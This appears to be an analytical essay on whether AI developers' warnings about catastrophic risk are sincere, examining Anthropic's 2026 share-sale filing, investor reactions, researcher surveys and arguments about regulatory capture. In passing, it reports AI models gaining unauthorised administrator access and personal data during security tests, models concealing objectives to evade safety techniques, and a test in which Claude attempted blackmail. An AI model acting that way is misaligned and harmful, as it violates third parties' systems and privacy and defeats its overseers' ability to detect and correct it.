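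On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. The incidents dated back to April, the same month Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it feared what attackers might do with such a model. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, when every developer had reason to search its records and expect questions.

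By the time of the S-1, the count had risen to four models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes the most serious case she found in the filing. A model used a password it had come across to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That conclusion is less disturbing than what METR and Redwood found at OpenAI, but Anthropic was assessing its own models.

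On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than OpenAI's pauses, and nobody outside the company can say how much it gave up by taking them. Its spending of computing power is more informative. Anthropic reported in September that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power it spent on AI research in a sample week in July. Although Anthropic is better known for its warnings, that share is below the "low double-digit percentage" that Kwon gave for alignment at OpenAI. The two companies may count different things, however, and much safety research needs people more than chips.

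### What the S-1 said

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board.

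Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Reuters had counted about 80 in a draft it saw in September. Mills puts the final risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's share sale. But the next longest on her chart, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers that has never claimed its products could cause a global catastrophe. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. The list from SpaceX, which owns xAI, was much shorter, at about 38 pages.

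The passage of the filing that made headlines warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the filing attributes such concerns to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers, regulators and others in the industry. The filing also warns that misaligned autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It adds that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

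Anthropic also told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect misalignment, or give its successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". This is one of the more specific warnings in the filing because it is based on how the company already works.

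In the section on insurance, Anthropic also wrote that after a catastrophe no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover the harm. Insurers' behaviour gives this some support. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times in 2025, reports that insurers had refused to sell the two companies comprehensive cover and that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover. But the insurers were worried about enormous jury awards in lawsuits, such as the copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, so their refusal is evidence that AI developers are risky to insure but very weak evidence about extinction.

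Other entries on the list include the possible loss of key staff, harm to Amodei's reputation, the dispute with the Pentagon, and the chance that people will come to see Claude as sentient and accuse Anthropic of "digital slavery".

### Why securities law rewards long lists

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement about something important, or left out something that made it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover their losses, up to the price they paid, except for any part the company can show had other causes. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If it had concealed a danger that later lowered the share price by $10, it could have owed buyers $9.8 billion.

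A company that warns too much faces no comparable consequence. Shareholders cannot sue because a disaster described in the prospectus did not happen. The regulator asks for concise, specific risk factors and requires a short summary if they run beyond 15 pages, which mildly discourages excessive warnings. A frightening list might also put off some buyers, but they have seen many such lists and know that lawyers write them to limit liability.

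A danger's appearance in an S-1 is therefore weak evidence that the company believes in it. Suppose a company that believes in a danger would list it 99 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would still list it 90 percent of the time to be safe. A reader who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the company believed in the danger should raise that estimate to only about 52 percent after finding it in the filing. Anthropic had even less choice than most companies about what to list, because its chief executive had spoken publicly of a 25 percent chance of disaster. Leaving the subject out of the prospectus would have helped anyone who later sued the company.

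The State of AI makes a stronger claim for the filing. It argues that for five years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, since the warnings set it apart from its rivals, whereas a risk factor is a statement made under legal liability. This argument holds for statements of fact, because investors could sue if Anthropic had invented or understated the password incident. But a sentence saying that AI "could" pose existential risks is almost impossible to prove false, so liability adds very little to its credibility.

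Courts have been tougher on companies that describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders sue over a warning that outsiders might misuse people's data, because they alleged that the company already knew of such misuse. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose past incidents as well as warn of future ones, which may explain why the S-1 discloses that four models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Press reports disagree about whether the filing also discloses past blackmail. IBTimes UK understood it to mean only that future systems might act in ways "resembling blackmail", while Mills reports an admission that existing models, including Anthropic's, had already done so. Mills's reading seems more likely, since Anthropic had published test results in 2025 in which Claude tried to blackmail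 a fictional engineer.

### Too alarming or not alarming enough

Mills calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings and the filing "unusually candid". Nolan's judgment is similar. Mowshowitz, who went through the document closely, came to nearly the opposite view, writing that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

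Mills and Mowshowitz disagree mainly because Mills compares the filing with other companies' filings, which seldom mention the end of humanity, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Mowshowitz writes for readers who already worry about AI, but he is not simply hostile to the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits it with bold stands, some of them taken at substantial cost.

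| Subject | In public | To investors, in the S-1 or its draft |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger: over 10 percent within a decade | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns; no reported probability |
| Slowing down | Amodei: a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Frequent new models are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" |
| AI that builds AI | It may arrive before people are ready | Models already do much of the work, and could pass on hidden flaws |
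| Spending on safety | About 6 percent of research computing in one week | "Resource-intensive", with uncertain returns; no figure in the draft |

Mowshowitz's comparison is the more useful test of consistency, and it shows that Anthropic used milder language with investors than its staff used with everybody else. If Anthropic thought that talk of extinction attracted capital, the prospectus was the obvious place to put more of it. Instead, its founders wrote in a letter to shareholders that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", which is also true of many ordinary tools. The investors had presumably heard the stronger warnings already, so Anthropic may have had no need to repeat them. Lawyers may also have written the milder wording, since a risk factor is supposed to describe harm to the shareholders' investment, and a numerical probability of extinction would be awkward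 to defend in court.

Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on the draft filing, notes that Anthropic told investors safety competes with chips and talent for limited funds. A company can believe this and still value safety, but this is a colder description than Anthropic usually gives the public.

The best support for the critics' theory is the S-1's discussion of AI that builds AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. The filing's statement that Claude may soon produce its own successors faster than people can check them describes both a danger and a possible source of great profit. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous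 AI while conceding that safety might fall behind.

Anthropic's public and investor statements about slowing down are more alike than they look. In his essay, Amodei asked the industry and governments to slow together. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the S-1, where Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would not slow down on its own. Amodei went further on the day trading began, writing that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". The message, carried in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, contains no condition about competitors. Taken literally, it restores much of what the company had dropped in February.

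Buyers in the offering had already committed their money when he said this. The founders' majority of the votes makes the promise easier to keep, because ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them, but Anthropic's computing contracts make it harder. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian article based on Reuters, reports that the company had committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80 percent of it under contracts that it could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. Spread evenly, that 80 percent comes to about $41 billion a year. Anthropic raised roughly $79.4 billion from its own sale of shares, not counting those sold by existing shareholders, which is enough to cover those payments for just under two years. This gives some support to Amodei's claim that the money strengthened the company's resolve, but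 Anthropic would still owe the payments during a pause.

### How investors responded

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Because demand was strong, it sold 980 million at $83, for $81.3 billion, about 26 percent more than 825 million shares would have raised at $78. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports an opening price of $111.50. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed at just over $97, up 17 percent from the offer price, on a day when US stock indexes reached seven-month lows.

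So investors bought the shares despite years of warnings and 93 pages of them in the prospectus. Whether the warnings helped the sale is less clear. In late October, around the time the S-1 became public, some investors' valuation of Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Reuters had published the passage about existential risk four weeks earlier, and its report on the fall described growing worry about whether spending on AI would pay off, so the timing is weak evidence that the risk factors frightened investors. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that third-quarter revenue, which disappointed some people, took about 4 percent off the company's value.

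In the week before the pricing, METR published a report on how fast AI was accelerating AI research, and the researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months" (Mowshowitz, *AI #194*). The offering grew despite these alarming forecasts. That fits the theory that alarm attracts investors, since faster progress means better products. But investors may instead have ignored the forecasts and responded to Claude Fable 5.2, a new model Anthropic released the same week.

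Revenue is a simpler explanation for the price. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* puts third-quarter growth at 47 percent over the previous quarter. A company growing that fast would command a high price even if its chief executive had never mentioned catastrophe. The abilities that attract customers also give the company something to warn about, as they did with Mythos Preview, so warnings and valuations would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

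SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, before its underwriters took up extra shares, with well under half as many pages of risk warnings as Anthropic's 93. The comparison is loose, because SpaceX also launches rockets, but it shows that investors will pay enormous sums without such long warnings. Investors' judgment of Anthropic could also change after the first day of trading. Truist, a financial firm, studied 32 of the largest share offerings and found that more than half of the stocks had dropped by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). One of the firm's analysts said he would not read the sale as "a verdict on AI".

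Share prices are an especially poor guide to what investors think about extinction. Mowshowitz observed that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds will perform identically. An investor who accepted Hubinger's 10 percent estimate would have reason to value the company at most a tenth lower, a smaller change than the shares' first-day move, and could not profit from being right. Investors have more reason to account for smaller disasters, because they would survive to bear the losses from a lawsuit or a ban. The price also reflects the views of people who chose to buy, and the most worried investors may have stayed away.

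Now that the shares trade daily, researchers can start to measure how Anthropic's warnings affect the price by comparing its movements after a warning with those on ordinary days. If unrelated news typically moves the price by 4 percent a day (an invented figure), they would need about 64 warnings to distinguish a 1 percent effect from chance. Each warning would have to come on a day without news about products, earnings or the rest of the AI industry, and such days were rare in November 2026.

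## What the cases and wider studies show about distortion

The table applies the five tests to the eight cases. The last column gives the direction in which each speaker erred.

| Case | Gain | History | Cost | Outside check | Consistency | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force on Soviet missiles | A bigger missile budget | Had the stake from the start | None visible | Satellites refuted the claim | Kept its list of suspected sites from the joint analysts | Exaggeration |
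| DuPont on CFCs | From doubt, and later perhaps from limits | Promised in 1974 to stop if the evidence showed harm | Small beside its total sales | Confirmed the danger | Changed position in 1986 and again in 1988 | Understatement |
| OpenAI on GPT-2 | Publicity of unknown value | Its charter had foreseen such decisions | Very small | Found believable text but hardly any misuse | Hedged throughout | Too early; the press exaggerated |
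| OpenAI on regulation | Political influence, but no protective licence | Altman's worry is older than OpenAI | Almost none before 2026 | None for extinction | Poor | Softer when a vote was near |
| Anthropic on regulation | Influence, offset by trouble with the Pentagon | Founders' worries are older than the company | Little for SB 53, more for refusing the Pentagon | None for catastrophe | Fair, though its draft bill is weaker than its framework | Unclear |
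| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | Publicity and large customers | Three of its leaders had helped to withhold GPT-2 | Lost sales, and exposure if the claim was false | Confirmed the ability | Fair | Small on ability; the benefit of secrecy is unproven |
| OpenAI on its agents | From silence | Had already silenced former staff | Two pauses and extra monitoring | Found worse behaviour than OpenAI had reported | Loud about AI, slow about itself | Understatement |
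| Anthropic's share sale | Unclear | Warned for years beforehand | Almost none for listing a risk | None for extinction | Milder to investors than to the public | Softer towards buyers |

Nearly every speaker had something to gain, so knowing that a speaker stood to gain does little to help tell true warnings from false ones. An outside check helps most, but nobody has one for the claim people argue about most, that AI could cause extinction. The AI developers do worst on consistency. OpenAI's warnings were mildest when it spoke to legislators about to vote, and Anthropic's were mildest when it spoke to investors about to buy.

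Whether a developer exaggerates or understates seems to depend more on the subject than on the company. Both companies spoke freely about what AI might do one day but were slower to discuss what their own systems had just done. Jacob Coxon made a related charge when he left Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were downplaying the potential power of what they were building, whereas critics usually accuse them of exaggerating it.

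Eight famous cases can't show how common distortion is, because cases become famous when somebody raises a loud alarm or fails to keep a secret. A company that described a risk accurately would attract no attention. Surveys and experiments avoid this problem but have others.

### Three arguments against a corporate plot

Some defenders of the developers think the matter is simple. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers the usual explanations of why companies warn of extinction, which are advertising, distraction and regulatory capture. He calls all three "clearly false", and argues that:

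- experts with no ties to the big AI companies are just as worried as experts who have them
- the executives who give the warnings gave the same ones before they had companies
- a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb"

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular newsletter, has his own stake because he helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI may destroy humanity. His reputation would suffer if the danger proved imaginary, which is a reason to check his evidence. Anyone can look up most of it.

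### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander relies for independent opinion on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey's fourth round. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

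The survey asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the average was 18 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

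So people who don't work for a developer also take such outcomes seriously. Staff of the leading developers were probably underrepresented in the sample, because their employers publish less and less at these venues. But the survey does not show that outsiders are as worried as developers' staff. Hubinger's 10 percent was for extinction within a decade, a much stronger claim than the median researcher's, because the survey's question had no deadline and also covered disasters that leave people alive but powerless. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, also found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would start to improve itself explosively.

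Critics have objected to the survey's wording for years. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, refused to take part in the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some made respondents assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction left out how it would happen.

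Wording can matter a great deal in these surveys. In the 2024 round, the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098, though the two achievements sound nearly the same. The answers about extinction have been steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the median answer was 5 percent for three of the four versions of the question and 10 percent for the other. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in the 2023 round gave a chance of at least 10 percent, depending on the wording.

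Asking researchers about extinction doesn't measure how often they think of it unprompted. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can see a one in ten chance of disaster and still worry more about something that is happening now. In AI Impacts' own survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers seem to share some of the executives' fears, but they rank them differently.

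The response rate is the more serious weakness, because worried people may be more likely to answer. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 34 percent instead of 51. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26 percent. Even if every researcher who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, about 760 published researchers still put the risk that high.

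AI Impacts gives reasons to think the bias is small. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers offered respondents $50, which also attracts people who aren't worried about AI. About 95 percent of people who answered any questions finished the survey. The most persuasive reason is that respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people had the same median in 2023 as the whole group, 5 percent. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is no less open to this bias, since its response rate was only 4 percent, according to AI Impacts.

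Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The question was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

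AI Impacts also has a stake, since some of its money came from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replies that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, and that it would be odd to spend so much on reducing bias only to reintroduce it. Apart from any influence from funders, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and who might well expect more danger as well as more benefit.

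Researchers also disagree widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 1 percent or less and a quarter at 25 percent or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes from this that the field can't agree on anything, and he is right that there is no consensus to appeal to. Researchers split almost evenly on the speed of development, with 34 percent saying they would be most optimistic if it were faster, 29 percent if it stayed the same and 34 percent if it were slower. Some well-qualified outsiders reject the claim about extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, whose criticism of Anthropic's figures for Mythos was among the best, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argued that building a virus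 takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that a design alone would usually fail.

The survey is also nearly two years old. In early October 2026, after a summer of accidents, the publication Cybernews ran a much smaller survey of 103 researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

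*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030. Losses of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, a threshold far below extinction. The experts also gave developers and governments the most responsibility for preventing the harm, a conclusion developers would have little reason to fund.

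### What the founders said before they had companies

Alexander's point about history holds up well for some of the executives. Altman publicly expressed worry about AI ten months before OpenAI was founded, and Amodei's record goes back further. Alexander links to a 62-page debate on AI risk from October 2013 between Amodei, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei was not working in the technology industry. Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He co-founded DeepMind two years later. The record is thinner for his co-founder Demis Hassabis, whose best-known early warning, to Elon Musk, dates from 2012, when DeepMind already existed.

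Alexander's phrase "the exact same warnings" is a little strong. In the 2017 interview he quotes, Amodei talked about safety and companies racing one another, but gave no probability of extinction. His remedy has hardly changed, though. In 2017 he hoped that AI organisations could learn to cooperate, and in September 2026 he proposed that they agree on how fast to proceed.

Alexander also quotes the New Yorker on a meeting at OpenAI in 2017. Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as an adviser on policy and ethics, proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money. If OpenAI's leaders had thought that alarm attracted investors, Brockman might have been more interested in the proposal. But this is one participant's memory of an old quarrel, and OpenAI may have learned the value of alarm later,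 perhaps from GPT-2.

All this is good evidence that the companies' financial interests did not create the fear, but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified. In 2010 hardly anyone in the field expected machines to surpass people soon. Those who did had reason both to worry and to found a company, since the same belief implies that AI will be dangerous and worth a fortune. Those who founded companies then hired people who agreed with them. A developer's leaders could therefore be sincere, consistent for fifteen years, and still far more alarmed than the evidence warrants.

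Selection affects the people who leave, too. Alexander cites Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although refusing might have cost him $2 million. Their sacrifices make it hard to doubt that they meant what they said. But people who find the risks moderate are unlikely to resign and call a reporter to say so.

The same problem arises with a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the first twelve interviews featured current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent. Palisade admits that it approached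 people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

Academics and charities also have something to gain. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, and some of them could apply for grants to do it. Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton as independent, but Hinton became independent only when he left Google in 2023. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. If that stake is a reason to suspect LeCun, Amodei's much larger stake is a reason to suspect him too.

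### Two forecasts with dates

Most warnings about AI, like OpenAI's about GPT-2, don't include a date by which the harm should happen. In 2025 Amodei made two predictions with timeframes, so people can check them. In March he said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. In May he told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

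The forecast about code was too early. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that AI agents wrote about half of its code. That was about 40 percentage points below Amodei's first figure, five months after the date he had predicted, even though Alphabet was well equipped to reach it. Anthropic itself came closer, but the "large and growing share" reported in its S-1 is still less than essentially all of its code. The prediction made Anthropic's best-selling kind of product look good, so if it was an exaggeration, it was closer to advertising than to alarm.

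The jobs forecast runs until May 2030, but so far its early end looks wrong. American unemployment was a little above 4 percent in early 2026, and a rise to even 10 percent would put nearly ten million more people out of work. Stanford economists who study payroll records have found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen behind by between a tenth and a fifth. These are the people Amodei was talking about, but the decline is well short of half, and economists dispute how much of it AI caused.

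Both forecasts expected change too soon. Researchers without companies seem to have tended to err the other way, judging by their own revisions. According to Portfolio, the median date by which they expected machines to outdo people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. We don't yet know the outcome, and the latest date may also be wrong, but a reader who trusted the academics in 2016 would have had to change their mind more than one who trusted Legg.

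Two predictions are too few to judge anybody by. In a third, he warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that he feared it might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The deadline for that prediction is September 2027. By then it should be possible to say whether models had that ability, although outsiders may never see it used if developers' precautions work.

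### Distraction

Critics such as Nicolas Kayser-Bril say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in all. They registered their plans beforehand to avoid choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits, then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

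The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, so that more worry about one risk must mean less about another.

The experiment is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's complaint, which was mainly about politicians. A voter can worry about extinction and discrimination at once without neglecting either, but a committee that spends its afternoon on extinction can't spend it on discrimination. Nobody has done a comparable experiment on legislators. Reading a few headlines is also different from reading them every day for three years.

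### Capture

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry might shape regulation for its own benefit. The table gives the number of interviews in which each channel of influence came up.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials take up | 15 |
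| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

Alarm could work through several of these channels, especially agenda-setting. But when the experts described the results they feared, they mainly mentioned no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. OpenAI's lobbying up to 2025 fits these fears better than it fits the accusations by Sacks and LeCun.

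These counts record what 17 experts thought in 2024, before California's SB 53 and the other state laws, and before the biggest political donations. They show how many of the experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. A company that wants less alarm about AI could also use most of these channels. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, expected developers' conflict of interest to push them to deny danger, as it had pushed tobacco and oil companies, because admitting it could lead to costly safety rules or even a ban. He wrote that before the executives of three leading developers signed a statement about extinction risk from AI, and his reasoning explains the behaviour of chip makers and investors better than that of the developers.

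### Whether alarm pays

Alexander's remaining argument, that a plot would be "incredibly dumb", depends on how alarm affects a company's business. If alarm reliably sold products, rivals such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek would presumably have copied it, and they have not. Amodei also published a very hopeful essay about the future of AI in October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for investors and had strong reason to use its best sales pitch. A company can still benefit from being the one that warns, much as one car maker can advertise safety even if not all the others do.

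The public has become hostile to AI. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 46 percent of registered voters had a negative view of it and 26 percent a positive one. In September the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted it to continue.

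The second poll doesn't show that the developers' warnings caused this. It began the day after Amodei's essay and within about a week of Coxon's resignation, but it had no comparison from before those events, and the NBC poll had found plenty of hostility six months earlier. Experts and the public also disagreed widely well before that. In a Pew survey from 2025 that Portfolio cites, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, but only 17 percent of adults did. The public would hardly be so much gloomier than the experts if it had simply picked up their fears.

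Hostility to AI began to cost investors money in November. On the Thursday after the Democrats won the midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell 6.4 percent and Nvidia fell 9.3 percent. The Irish Times' *US stocks drop sharply as Democrats win raises fears about AI investment* (2026) puts the day's loss in a broad index of American shares at $3.2 trillion. Investors feared that the winners would slow the construction of data centres and regulate AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wanted a "full-on pause" in frontier development, arguing that technology was outpacing safety. The developers themselves had been making that argument since the summer.

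That gives Alexander some support, but most of the anger was about data centres. According to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026), voters had revolted because they expected the centres to use up water and energy, and investors already doubted that the spending would pay off. The losses also fell mainly on companies that had not raised the alarm, such as Nvidia and other chip makers. Two weeks later Anthropic, which had warned more than anyone, sold its shares above the price range it had first set. If alarm does hurt the industry, a single company may still gain while its rivals share the cost, which is the reverse of the problem Olson described.

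By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had far more to lose from alarm than when they were start-ups, yet they warned more forcefully than ever. That counts against the idea that they warn because they gain from it, though they may have misjudged how much the warnings would hurt them.

No published study seems to isolate what a developer's warnings do to its sales, its share price or the trust people place in it. Polls measure attitudes to AI as a whole, and the market fell because of an election. A developer could test the effect on sales without much difficulty by showing a warning to a random half of its prospective customers and comparing how much each half bought, but it would have no obligation to publish the result.
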